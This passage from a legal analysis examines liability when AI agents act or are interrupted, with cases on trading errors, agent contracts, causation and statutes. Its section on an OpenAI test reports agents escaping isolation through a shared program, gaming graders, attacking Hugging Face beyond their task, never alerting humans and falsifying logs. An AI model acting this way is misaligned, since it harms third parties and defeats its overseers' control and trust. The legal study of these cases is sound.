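| What the trader meant to sell | | $58 million |
| What the trader entered | 349 | $444 billion |
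| Blocked by limits the trader could not override | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the electronic trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Sent to the trading algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended by other controls after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Sold before the cancellation | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The algorithm divided the orders into small pieces to sell over the day, so it sold far less than it might have. At 9:07 the trader saw an unexpected, rapidly growing position in another system and found the error. After several attempts, they cancelled everything at 9:10:30. An index of European shares had fallen by just over 4 per cent, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

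The people who should have interrupted the trades sooner had plenty of warning. The desk that normally monitored such orders was short-staffed that morning and had passed the job to another desk, which received 284 alerts about oversized orders within seconds but did not act on them. While Citigroup's own orders were selling, that desk was answering clients' questions about the falling market and checking newswires for the cause. A separate monitoring team emailed about the problem at 9:31, twenty minutes after the cancellation.

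### What the cancellation could not change

British rules require firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill function that can cancel all unexecuted orders immediately, but it does nothing about completed sales. An investor whose own software had sold shares at 9:00 because of the fall was no better off at 9:11. (That investor would struggle to sue Citigroup in negligence, since the loss was purely financial.)

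Suppose an outside supplier's AI agent had made the error, and Citigroup's trader had cancelled the order at the same point as in the real case. The supplier could not call the cancellation a superseding cause of the $1.4 billion in sales, because they had already happened. It could argue only that Citigroup should have cancelled sooner. If the shares sold at an even pace, cancelling within a minute of the alerts would have limited the sales to about $110 million. If the $48 million loss was also spread evenly across the sales, about $4 million of it would have occurred even with the faster cancellation. The supplier could not blame Citigroup's delay for that part, but the two firms could dispute the rest.

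About a quarter of the sales would have come after 9:07, when the trader knew something was wrong and was trying to stop them. Responsibility for those sales depends on why the cancellation took several attempts. If the control was slow or confusing, the firm that designed it has a weak case for blaming the person who used it.

The regulators punished Citigroup mainly for its controls. Its New York desk had limited the total value of an order since May 2013, and the same limit in London would have stopped the whole basket. The FCA fined the firm £27,766,200. It started from £72.12 million, which was 15 per cent of the relevant revenue since May 2013, and cut this by 45 per cent to give credit for improvements to the controls, cooperation and a second regulator's planned penalty. It gave no credit for the trader's cancellation. Settling early reduced the remainder by 30 per cent.

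The Prudential Regulation Authority imposed the second fine, of £33,880,000 (*Final Notice*, 2024). According to the barristers' chambers 11KBW (2024), this was the regulator's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules. The two fines totalled £61,646,200, more than the trading loss.

### A sponsorship agreed overnight

Citigroup never disputed that the orders were its own, but a person whose AI agent makes a deal can sometimes deny having made it. Yao recounts a *New York Times* report from March 2026 about Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman told the organisers that he could not pay.

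Being asleep is a poor defence by itself. The Singapore Court of Appeal relied on an English case in which software issued policies without the insurers' knowledge, and the insurers were still bound by them. But those insurers had set the conditions for each policy in advance, while Heyneman had set no terms for a sponsorship.

When a human representative makes a deal, courts first ask whether the representative had actual authority. Actual authority covers what the principal, the person represented, told the representative to do and whatever is reasonably needed to do it. Someone asked to arrange meetings in Davos could perhaps pay a small booking fee. A five-figure sponsorship is a different kind of commitment, and Heyneman had not asked for one.

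Heyneman could still be bound by apparent authority, which protects an outsider who reasonably believes the representative is authorised to make the deal. That belief must come from something the principal said or did, so a representative cannot create apparent authority just by claiming to have it. If Heyneman had let the software write from his own email account, under his own name, the businessman could reasonably have taken the messages as his. If the messages had been labelled as coming from an AI agent looking for speaking slots, a careful organiser would have asked Heyneman to confirm before relying on a promise of 24,000 francs.

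Mance raised the same problem in *Quoine*. He questioned whether the exchange could have had even apparent authority to sell about 3,000 bitcoin on Pulsar's behalf when Pulsar owned 13.5, but neither side had argued the point.

The comparison with a human representative is imperfect. The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006) treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as legal agents. A court that followed it strictly would ask whether the organisers could reasonably read the messages as Heyneman's own. It would usually reach the same answer, because that question also depends on what he had let them see.

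### Disowning the deal

A principal can also approve an unauthorised deal afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. The approval makes the deal binding from the start, provided the principal knew the important facts. Conduct can also count as approval. For example, if Heyneman had read the agreement and then let the organisers display his company's name as a sponsor, he could hardly have refused to pay.

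If he was bound, refusing to pay was a breach of contract, much like Quoine's reversal. If the organisers then sold the sponsorship to someone else for 15,000 francs, they could claim the other 9,000 from him. If he was not bound, he was entitled to refuse and owed them nothing for the lost deal.

He would still have needed to speak up promptly. A person who knows that someone is relying on an unauthorised promise and says nothing may have to pay for the resulting loss. If Heyneman had waited a week while the organisers spent 2,000 francs on banners, they could have tried to recover that money even without a binding sponsorship.

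An outsider who loses a deal because a human representative lacked authority can normally claim against the representative. Nobody can sue the software, so the organisers would have to claim against the firms behind it. Yao would hold the developer, tool provider or deployer responsible if it let the agent agree to payments without a spending limit or a confirmation step.

Yao reaches this result by comparing the user to someone who hires an independent contractor. That comparison suits accidents better than contracts. A builder hired this way can still bind a client to an order for bricks if the client has led the supplier to think the builder has authority to place it. A court would therefore have to settle the question of authority first. Yao's division of fault could then help it decide whether Heyneman could recover the cost from the firm that supplied the agent.

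The organisers threatened to bar Heyneman from the event, which was a quicker way to pressure him than a lawsuit, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. A court would probably treat that payment as a new and much smaller bargain. The payment would be weak evidence that he had approved the sponsorship, because he had already refused to pay for it, and a principal cannot approve only part of a deal.

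## OpenAI and Hugging Face: when other agents join or stop the action

Sebastian Heyneman's sponsorship deal was the work of one agent, but in July 2026 about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. After two days, Hugging Face's staff and its own AI agents shut out the attacking agents that were still active. The attack would probably have gone ahead even if any one agent had been absent, so it is hard to say what each one caused. This matters less for deciding who is responsible, because OpenAI was running all of them.

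### A test that left the laboratory

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to attack software through a particular flaw. OpenAI (2026) explains that it had reduced the models' safeguards against hacking in order to measure their full ability. It relied instead on isolating the agents, which had no direct internet access and no approved way to contact one another.

They did share a program that supplied software packages. Agents discovered that they could use it to leave each other messages and exploit its flaws to reach the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on this message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. The three researchers, two from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They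 had to leave most of the reading to AI agents running on one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, so their totals deserve more trust than their summaries of the agents' reasoning.

Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that came up on the message board. The agents looked for ways to cheat and within hours had worked out how to produce the right answers, but they wrongly expected a grader to read their records and reject any answer they had not reached by the intended route. Most of the agents that entered Hugging Face's systems were apparently trying to find out how the grading worked. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's timeline, which describes an attempt to steal the solutions.

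The agents opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected to such tests, and obtained internal credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no tampering with its public models, but the company had to rebuild machines and replace credentials.

### Who could have stopped the agents

| Date in 2026 | Who could have acted | What they knew |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call staff | Agents in an ExploitGym test were using the shared program to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network |
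| 5 to 7 July | OpenAI's incident responders | Agents had taken administrator-level control of the program |
| 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face | Once it detected the intrusion, that AI agents were responsible, but not who ran them |
| 19 and 20 July | OpenAI | Agents were attacking its own systems and had held credentials stolen from Hugging Face |

OpenAI's staff had the best opportunity to stop the agents. On 27 June they traced suspicious activity to the test and advised that nobody needed to stop it. A week later the agents' traffic knocked out the shared program. The responders took it offline and fixed the flaw the agents had used. The tests resumed on 7 July, before the leaders in charge of incident response understood the significance of the message board. Agents built a new one the next day, then found a different flaw that nobody had known about.

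OpenAI's best evidence that it took care is that it fixed the first flaw. But staff had just learned that these agents would keep searching for a way out, and the fix did not stop the search. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It could hardly argue that the on-call staff's advice was a superseding cause, because it employed them to deal with such alerts.

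The agents could also have raised the alarm. They had developed their own rules that let one agent stop another's plan by posting HOLD or VETO. When one asked whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent dropped it. At least one agent refused to join the attack. Many others noted that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found between three and six cases in which an agent considered telling a human, and none in which an agent did. One agent wrote in its notes that there was no user to notify. Developers that want agents to report each other need to give them a way to contact someone.

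People also fail to interrupt. Perez recounts that in February 2026, riders at a Massachusetts station passed a man caught at the bottom of an escalator for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later. Like the agents, the riders probably had no legal duty to step in.

Most of the intrusion's activity had ended before Hugging Face acted, though Hugging Face gets the credit for stopping it. At about 1:30 a.m. on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same time. The investigators could not find out why. On 13 July Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents and asked the host of an outside machine the agents were using to do the same. It did not know the agents were OpenAI's, so it could not ask OpenAI to switch them off. Agents inside OpenAI kept attacking the company's own systems,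 and OpenAI stopped the tests only after a new alert on 19 July.

If Hugging Face claimed damages, OpenAI could point to mistakes by Hugging Face, whose systems had run code hidden in uploaded datasets. The attack also spread over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since improved its alerts so that they reach a responder within minutes on any day. A jury might reduce the damages for these failings, but under section 452 of the Restatement (Second) they would not free OpenAI from liability, because Hugging Face had never agreed to supervise the test and nobody had warned it that one was under way.

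The incident also shows that agents can falsify interaction logs. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained false entries, because agents had learned to make the record show one command while they ran another. The cases investigators found were small tests, but a court that relies on a log to decide which agent did what needs to know whether the agents could alter it.

### The argument from unpredictability

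OpenAI did not tell any agent to attack Hugging Face, so it could argue that the agents' own choice was a superseding cause. This defence from unpredictability rests on the idea that training a learning system is more like coaching than programming, and *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions* expects it to fail. The agents' choice also looks deliberate, and courts used to treat deliberate wrongs as breaking the chain of causation almost automatically. In a 1910 Kentucky case, a railway had spilled petrol in a street, and the court held that it would escape liability if someone had lit the petrol on purpose, but not if he had been careless while lighting a cigar.

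However, the victim can sue an arsonist, and the railway does not control one. OpenAI chose the agents' task, supplied their computers and could turn them off. A statute in California, where OpenAI is based, also bars the defence that an AI system acted autonomously.

A better answer is that OpenAI could not easily blame the danger its isolation was supposed to contain, just as a zoo that lets a tiger escape could not easily blame the tiger. The first risk OpenAI lists for its network controls to address is "unauthorized or uncontrolled outbound network activity", which is what happened when agents got onto the internet and broke into another company.

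OpenAI could still win by showing that it had been careful. If a competent company would have trusted the same isolation, the unknown flaw would be a good reason to find that OpenAI was not negligent. That defence is about the company's conduct, and a jury would probably focus on the decision to restart the tests on 7 July.

Schneier asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and compares the incident to the Morris worm. Robert Morris, a graduate student, released the worm onto the internet in 1988, and it disabled thousands of computers. An appeals court upheld his conviction because he had meant to enter other people's computers, even if he had not meant to damage them. Nobody has shown that anyone at OpenAI intended the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems, so the comparison mostly helps OpenAI, although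 a negligence claim would not require intent.

### How broadly to describe the danger

Whether OpenAI should have foreseen the harm depends on how a court describes it. Abungu (2026) predicts in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* that people injured by AI agents will describe the risk in general terms, while defendants will describe the exact chain of events. Both sides could do so here.

| Description of the harm | Could OpenAI have foreseen it by 7 July? |
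| --- | --- |
| An AI agent causes trouble of some kind | Yes |
| Agents on a hacking test get out and break into another company's computers | Yes |
| The agents cooperate through a message board and attack a company that may hold test material | Arguably |
| About 700 agents enter Hugging Face through newly found flaws to learn about a grader that did not exist | No |

The first description is too broad, because it would make every accident involving an agent foreseeable. The last is too narrow, because courts do not require exact foresight, as *Derdiarian* showed. The second is the best because it describes the reason for isolating the agents. The scope-of-risk test in section 34 of the Restatement (Third) supports the same choice.

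The third is uncertain because of what OpenAI's staff had noticed. An internal team had seen message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. Earlier that month, an agent in a training run had used someone's exposed credential to look for a missing file on Hugging Face, but OpenAI does not say whether anyone noticed at the time.

Abungu argues that unpredictability does not excuse developers, because they choose to give up some control over their systems, and some understanding of them, for better performance, and so should bear the risk. OpenAI's training supports this argument. The company had trained the main model in the attack to be persistent and to work with other agents, and the training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round obstacles by unintended means. After the incident, OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs and found that this behaviour had increased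 as the training went on.

Abungu's proposed reform would only partly help Hugging Face. In states that use foreseeability to decide whether a defendant owed a duty at all, Abungu would have courts treat physical injury by a misaligned, malfunctioning or misused agent as foreseeable. The proposal covers personal injury, so a court would have to extend it to a computer intrusion. Hugging Face could then more easily establish a duty, but Abungu would keep the detailed, case-by-case inquiry into carelessness and proximate cause, so the parties would still argue over how to describe the harm.

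A defendant can sometimes win that argument. In *Kent v. Commonwealth* (2002), another case in the *Texas Law Review* note, a parole board released a murderer who later shot a police officer. The court found the shooting too unforeseeable for the state to be liable. But the board had given up custody of the man, whereas OpenAI was still running the agents when they attacked.

### Three commands, one deletion

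Hugging Face would not need to prove which of the 700 agents caused its loss. The attack would not have happened without OpenAI's test, so the test satisfies the "but for" requirement even if no single agent does. A claimant can't use this argument when the agents belong to different firms.

Suppose three firms' agents have access to the same customer database. Because of careless design, each agent sends a command to delete it, and the three commands take effect together. If any one agent had done nothing, the other two would still have deleted the database. The "but for" test, applied to each firm in turn, would therefore clear all three, and the owner would recover nothing because more than one firm was at fault.

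The law makes an exception for such cases. Under section 27 of the Restatement (Third), an act is a factual cause of harm if it alone would have caused that harm at the same time. American courts developed this rule in fire cases such as *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), where a fire started by the railway merged with another and burned the claimant's property. The railway could be liable even if the other fire would have destroyed everything by itself. All three firms' commands are therefore factual causes, and the owner can recover from each firm that was negligent, subject to the state's rules on dividing damages.

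This depends on timing, however. If one command had arrived a second before the others, it alone would have deleted the database, and the other two would have had nothing to delete. The senders of those two might have been just as careless, but they would not have caused the loss. Logs that record only the minute would not be precise enough to determine who was liable.

The legal rule identifies the causes but doesn't measure how much each contributed. The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a measure in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). They count the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on a particular act. If that number is *k*, the act's degree of responsibility is 1/(1 + *k*). In the database example, any one command would make a difference only if the other two were absent, so *k* is 2 and each agent's degree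 of responsibility is 1/3.

The results change if the database has a safeguard that requires more than one command. In each row below, all three agents send one.

| Commands needed to delete the database | *k* for each agent | Degree of responsibility | Total for the three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 2 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Two | 1 | 1/2 | 1 1/2 |
| Three | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Only the first row adds up to 1, so a court could not simply read these figures as percentages of fault. They also don't measure carelessness, so a firm that ignored ten warnings would score the same 1/3 as one that took every sensible precaution.

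Chockler and Halpern use a separate measure, the degree of blame, to account for what someone believed before acting. Suppose one firm thought there was an 80 per cent chance that its agent was the only one sending a command, and a 20 per cent chance that two others were doing the same. Its degree of blame is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1/3, or about 0.87, even though its command turned out to matter much less than it expected.

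The score also depends on whether we count agents or firms. If one of the three firms had run eight agents instead of one, and each of the ten agents had sent a sufficient command, every agent would score 1/10, but each firm would still score 1/3. Counting by firm is better for liability, because otherwise a company could make each decision look trivial by adding more agents. A jury could still give the firm with eight agents a larger share if running so many was careless.

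### When one agent halts another

An agent can also cause harm by stopping another agent from preventing it. Suppose the main cooling unit in a cold store holding medicines worth $200,000 fails at night because its manufacturer was negligent. The store's maintenance agent begins to start a backup unit, which takes a minute. After forty seconds, an agent that manages the building's electricity detects an unusual surge and halts the maintenance agent. The backup never starts, and the medicines spoil.

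The cooling unit's failure and the halt both pass the "but for" test, since the medicines would have survived if either had not happened. The electricity agent did nothing to the medicines, but the law treats blocking a rescue as more than inaction. Section 327 of the Restatement (Second) makes a person liable for negligently preventing someone from giving necessary aid if they had reason to know about the aid. In *Soldano v. O'Daniels* (1983), a bartender refused to let a man use the telephone to call the police about a threat in another bar, and the threatened person was shot dead. A California appeals court allowed the claim against the bartender's employer to proceed.

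Those rules mainly protect people, and a court might be less willing to apply them to medicines. The owner would also have to prove that the backup would probably have worked. Evidence that it started in 70 per cent of such failures would normally be enough. If it started in only 40 per cent, the claim over the halt would usually fail, though the claim against the manufacturer would not.

The halt would probably not free the manufacturer from liability. A failed cooling unit is dangerous because the goods may get warm, and a backup's interruption during an electrical surge is hardly extraordinary. A jury might put 60 per cent of the fault on the manufacturer and 40 per cent on whoever ran the electricity agent.

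If a separate energy company ran that agent, the store could collect $120,000 from the manufacturer and $80,000 from the energy company. If the store ran both agents, the 40 per cent would be its own fault, so it would recover only the $120,000 and bear the other $80,000 itself.

The energy company's share of the blame would depend partly on what the electricity agent could find out about the rescue. If the maintenance agent had announced that it was starting an emergency backup, in a form the electricity agent could read, the energy company would have little excuse for a system that ignored the message. If there was no announcement, the store would bear some of the blame. The time allowed for a reply also matters, because silence after a short wait is poor evidence that anyone agreed. One of OpenAI's agents announced a risky step, gave the others only about forty seconds to veto it, and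 went ahead when none replied.

### A stranger's order to stop

The electricity agent in this example had a legitimate role in the building, but an interruption can also come from an impostor. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), by Natalie Shapira and colleagues, describes a study in which researchers tried to mislead AI agents that had email accounts and could run commands on a computer. On the chat service Discord, one tester took the display name of an agent's owner. The agent noticed the different account in an existing conversation, but when the tester opened a new private conversation under the same name, it accepted the false identity and obeyed an order to shut down.

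OpenAI's agents ran into a similar problem on their message board, where anyone could post under any name. One agent accidentally used another's name and set off an action that neither had intended. Agents then began to sign important messages cryptographically so that others could check who had sent them, and at least 19 had done so by 13 July. One agent still seems to have acted on a signed order without checking the signature.

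Perez points out that American law has not settled who may stop an AI system or who is responsible for a wrongful stop. Ordinary negligence law still provides part of the answer. If an impostor had shut down the cold store's maintenance agent, the impostor would be liable for the medicines. But a firm that let anyone with the right display name stop the agent could not easily call the impostor a superseding cause, because identity checks exist to keep strangers from giving orders. A customer whose medicines spoiled could claim against that firm if the impostor had disappeared.

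The law lets people take reasonable steps to defend their property, so Hugging Face needed nobody's permission to block agents that were attacking its computers, and it would not have had to compensate OpenAI for a ruined test. People have less protection when they interfere with a harmless system to save their property from another danger. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation* (1910), a crew reasonably kept their ship tied to a dock during a storm, but the ship's owner had to pay for the damage to the dock. By the same reasoning, a tenant who halts a neighbour's agent to keep enough electricity for their freezer may be entitled to do so but still have to pay for the neighbour's loss.

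Developers therefore have to balance the risk that a bystander can't stop a harmful agent because only its owner is allowed to, against the risk that an impostor will stop an agent that anyone can interrupt. One solution is to let anyone pause the agent in a safe state, but to require proof of identity from whoever tells it to delete something, change its instructions or start again. This would not have helped the cold store, where even a short pause spoiled the medicines. An agent carrying out a rescue needs stricter control over who can interrupt it.

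## Statutes that assign responsibility in advance

A jury would have to divide the cold store's loss after the medicines had spoiled, but some legislatures have tried to settle parts of such disputes in advance. Britain has defined when a person becomes responsible for a self-driving car that has asked them to take over. The European Union makes a manufacturer pay the victim in full even if someone else's interruption contributed to the harm. California bars companies from arguing that their AI system acted on its own.

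### Britain's transition period

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets the government authorise a car to drive itself in particular places and conditions. Someone who could take control from their seat but leaves the driving to the car is the "user-in-charge", and commits no offence through the way the car drives. This immunity doesn't cover the user's own condition or qualifications, so police could still charge someone who was drunk or had no licence.

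Only people who do not have to watch the road get this protection. Under the Act, a car is not travelling autonomously if someone is monitoring it so that they can step in immediately. Neither the operator in the Tempe crash nor George McGee in his Tesla would therefore have had immunity.

If an authorised car needs to hand back control, it issues a "transition demand", which gives the user a set period to take over. The government must design its rules so that any lawful user, including a disabled one, can perceive the demand and has enough time to prepare. The car must keep driving safely and legally during that period and give another alert when it ends. If the user still hasn't taken over, the car must deal with that safely.

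Suppose a woman is watching a film while her car drives along a motorway. The car detects roadworks and gives her ten seconds to take over. (The Act itself sets no figure.)

| Seconds after the demand | What happens | Could she be guilty of a driving offence? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | The car, still driving itself, hits a van | No |
| 6 | She takes the wheel when the car is already swerving, steers competently and still hits the van | No |
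| 6 | She takes the wheel, glances back at the film and hits the van | Yes |
| 12 | She has not responded, and the car stops safely but where stopping is illegal | Yes |
| 12 | She has not responded, and the car breaches its safety requirements by driving on at full speed into the van | No |

A driver who takes over while the car is making a mistake gets much the same allowance as the master of the *Manchester Regiment*. She is responsible for what follows only if her own driving falls below the standard of a careful and competent driver.

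The Act's deadline replaces much of the inquiry under section 452 of the Restatement (Second) into whether a duty has passed to someone else. The deadline is harsh on a user who needs eleven seconds instead of ten. But the car must still be able to cope if the user misses the deadline, so a distracted person is not the only safeguard.

The user would have to prove that she was in charge and that the transition period had not ended, so the car's time-stamped records would be essential. If she blames the way the car handled her failure to respond, she needs only enough evidence to raise the issue. The prosecution must then disprove her claim beyond reasonable doubt.

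The Act also creates an offence for strangers who interfere with self-driving cars. For example, someone who deliberately and dangerously puts an object on a road could face up to 14 years in prison if this makes a car break a traffic rule and kill somebody. Blaming the car's reaction would be a weak defence, because that reaction is part of the offence. This provision does not extend to Scotland.

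None of these rules was in force on 12 June 2026. Since 1 January 2026, however, the related offence of tampering with a vehicle has included interfering with its self-driving software.

### Britain's insurers pay first

The user's immunity covers only criminal offences. The *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* covers compensation in Britain, and its insurance rules have been in force since 21 April 2021. They apply to vehicles that the government has listed as able to drive themselves safely, and the list was empty when Parliament passed the 2024 Act.

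If an insured vehicle on the list causes or partly causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must pay for injuries and most property damage. The victim does not have to prove that anyone was careless or that the vehicle was defective. The insurer can then claim the money from anyone else who is liable to the victim, such as the manufacturer or another driver.

For example, a delivery driver cuts in front of a self-driving car, which swerves and hits a cyclist who has ridden through a red light. The cyclist's losses are £500,000, and a court finds him 20 per cent to blame. He collects £400,000 from the car's insurer, which then has to pursue the delivery driver and the manufacturer.

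This would have helped the pedestrian in the Cruise crash. The Act treats two or more causally related accidents as one, so a British court that read it literally might have made the robotaxi's insurer pay for the injuries the Nissan caused as well. The insurer, not the pedestrian, would then have had to find the driver who fled.

The insurer has this special liability only for a car that was driving itself, so an override complicates a claim. Suppose the car drifts towards a lorry, and the woman in the driver's seat grabs the wheel, hits the central barrier and breaks her arm. If she had let the car hit the lorry, the insurer would have owed her compensation. Because she took over, she must persuade a court that the car had already caused the accident. Other victims could have the same problem if she steered sensibly, since ordinary motor insurance pays them only if the driver was at fault.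 This is a weakness in the Act, because a user should not risk losing compensation by trying to prevent a crash.

A user's own carelessness can also reduce what she recovers. She gets nothing if the accident was wholly due to her negligence in letting the car start driving itself when that was inappropriate, such as in thick fog. An insurer may refuse to pay her if the accident resulted directly from a software change she knew the policy prohibited, or from her failure to install an update she should have known was safety-critical.

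*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface, treats the two British Acts as a model for AI agents. It suggests that prompts or override features could return responsibility to users who are able and required to intervene. That is sensible if the prompt meets conditions like those for cars, which a one-line message with thirty seconds to act, as in the boiler example, would not. The brief overstates the protection the 2018 Act gives users when it says the Act shields them from civil claims. The Act expressly leaves other people's liability unchanged, so a victim or an insurer can still pursue a careless user.

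### Germany expects the driver to notice

Germany added a handover rule to its Road Traffic Act in 2017. A driver may turn away from the road while an approved system is driving, but must stay alert enough to resume control. Drivers must take over "without undue delay" if the system signals them to, or if they realise, or should realise from obvious circumstances, that conditions no longer suit the system.

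Suppose the film-watcher's car enters a sudden snowstorm and issues no takeover request. In Britain she would keep her immunity, but in Germany she would have to take over as soon as she saw the snow. If she never looked up, a German court would have to decide whether the storm was obvious to someone who was legally allowed to look away. The German rule is reasonable when other drivers are sounding their horns or the car is shaking violently, but it is harder to justify when the only clue is a road sign she had no duty to watch for.

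German law requires the system to give the driver notice with enough time to spare, but it sets no period during which the driver is safe from blame. A court must therefore judge whether six seconds was an undue delay, given what the driver was doing and what the system had told them.

That uncertainty matters less to victims, because the keeper of a car, usually its owner, is liable up to a statutory limit for injuries caused by its operation, even without fault. The driver is also liable unless they can show that they were not at fault. Cars with these systems must record when control passes between the driver and the system, and when the system asks the driver to take over, so the parties should at least be able to agree on the timing.

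### The EU rule on other people's mistakes

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), covers products of all kinds, expressly including software. A manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it took reasonable care. Under article 13(1), a third party's act or omission that also contributed to the harm does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim.

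Suppose a kitchen robot is carrying a pot of boiling soup. A visitor thinks the robot is about to hit a child and presses stop. The robot cuts the power to its arms and drops the pot. The soup scalds the owner's father, whose losses are €100,000. A court finds that the robot was defective because it should have held on to the pot, and that the visitor was careless and 40 per cent to blame. The father can still collect the full €100,000 from the manufacturer. National law determines whether the manufacturer can recover €40,000 from the visitor. An American court that applied several liability would order the manufacturer to pay only €60,000.

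Article 13(2) allows a court to reduce or refuse compensation if the victim, or anyone for whom the victim is responsible, was at fault. The father could therefore lose some or all of his compensation if he had pressed the button carelessly himself. A court should hesitate to reduce compensation for someone who pressed stop in alarm, since he was using the control for its intended purpose.

Article 13(1) applies when the defect and a third party both caused the damage, and the victim still has to prove that the defect was a cause. The manufacturer can therefore still argue that an interruption broke the chain of causation. If the robot had held the pot safely after stopping and the visitor had then knocked it over, the manufacturer could argue that no defect in the robot had contributed. But if the manufacturer accepts that a defect contributed, it cannot ask for its liability to be reduced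 because the visitor contributed too.

The 1985 directive had a similar rule. The important change is that software developers can no longer avoid it by arguing that software is not a product. The new directive also requires courts to consider whether a product can learn after its sale. If a product's purpose is to prevent damage, they must consider any failure to prevent it, which would help someone injured when a separately sold emergency stop did not work.

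A court can also order a manufacturer to disclose relevant records once the victim has presented a plausible claim. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the manufacturer can try to rebut that presumption. Like the American rule on lost records, this rule does not apply to a developer that never kept an interaction log.

The directive would have done little for the companies that lost data to software agents. Only individuals can claim compensation under it, and they can claim for destroyed data only if they did not use the data for professional purposes. A family whose agent deleted its photographs could claim the cost of recovering them, but PocketOS could not claim for its bookings. A family would also have an advantage over Replit's business customers, because a manufacturer cannot use a contract to limit what it owes under the directive.

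### Which countries have adopted the directive

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December. In late summer, the law firm Reed Smith reported in *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished and twelve other countries had draft laws. It knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

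*Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Germany's parliament passed the new law on 8 October and that the official gazette published it on 27 October. Austria still had only a ministry draft on 4 December.

If a country misses the deadline, a victim there cannot normally enforce the directive directly against a private company. A court must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as it can, and the victim may be able to claim compensation from the state for the delay. The old rule on third parties still applies in the meantime, but a software developer could argue that its program is not a product.

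National laws will also differ on whether to allow the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Germany is keeping this defence for most products, while Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it. The developer of an unpredictable AI agent may therefore be able to raise it in Germany but not in Finland.

### California bars one defence

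The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, applies to defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. They may not argue that the system "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

Nobody had yet won a case with this argument, according to the Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025). Air Canada had made a similar argument in *Moffatt*, describing its chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

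TechNet, an industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that judges would go further and exclude any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) had already explained that plaintiffs would still have to prove every element of their claims and that defendants could present evidence. In September 2025 senators wrote the defendants' right to present evidence into the bill. Defendants can still raise "any other affirmative defense, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and may offer evidence about the comparative fault of "any other person or entity".

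Suppose an AI agent directs the forklifts in a Fresno warehouse and sends one down an aisle closed for repairs. A supervisor halts it. The forklift stops so sharply that its load falls on a visiting electrician, who sues the agent's developer.

| The developer's argument | Does the statute allow it? |
| --- | --- |
| The agent chose the closed aisle by itself | No |
| The warehouse had stacked the load so badly that it would have fallen anyway | Yes, as evidence about causation |
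| Nobody could have foreseen a halt in that aisle | Yes, as evidence about foreseeability |
| The supervisor's halt was a superseding cause | Yes, as another affirmative defence |
| The warehouse had ignored two warnings about sharp stops | Yes, as evidence of comparative fault |
| The agent should bear 40 per cent of the fault | Probably not, because it is neither a person nor a legal entity |

The statute therefore has little effect on disputes about interruptions. The developer can still use every argument available before 2026 to blame the supervisor, though it may not win. The electrician's best reply would be the same as the boiler firm's, that a developer must expect people to press stop.

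The hardest argument to classify is that nobody could have foreseen what a learning system would do. A developer would call this evidence about foreseeability, which the statute allows, while the electrician would call it the autonomy defence under another name. A sensible judge would admit evidence about what the developer's tests had revealed and what other developers knew, since that concerns the developer's own conduct, but would not accept the agent's independence as an excuse in itself.

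If another company's agent had halted the forklift, the developer could blame that company for running the agent carelessly. The other company could not reply that its agent had acted by itself, because the statute would apply to that company too. The jury would have to divide the fault between the two companies, and the statute gives no formula for doing so.

### Europe's stop button

The EU's AI Act regulates "high-risk" AI systems, including some used in recruitment, credit scoring and the safety of water supplies. Under article 14(4)(e), the provider, meaning the developer, must enable the people overseeing such a system to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. Article 26(5) requires the deployer to suspend use and promptly inform the provider or distributor and the authorities if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed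 may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

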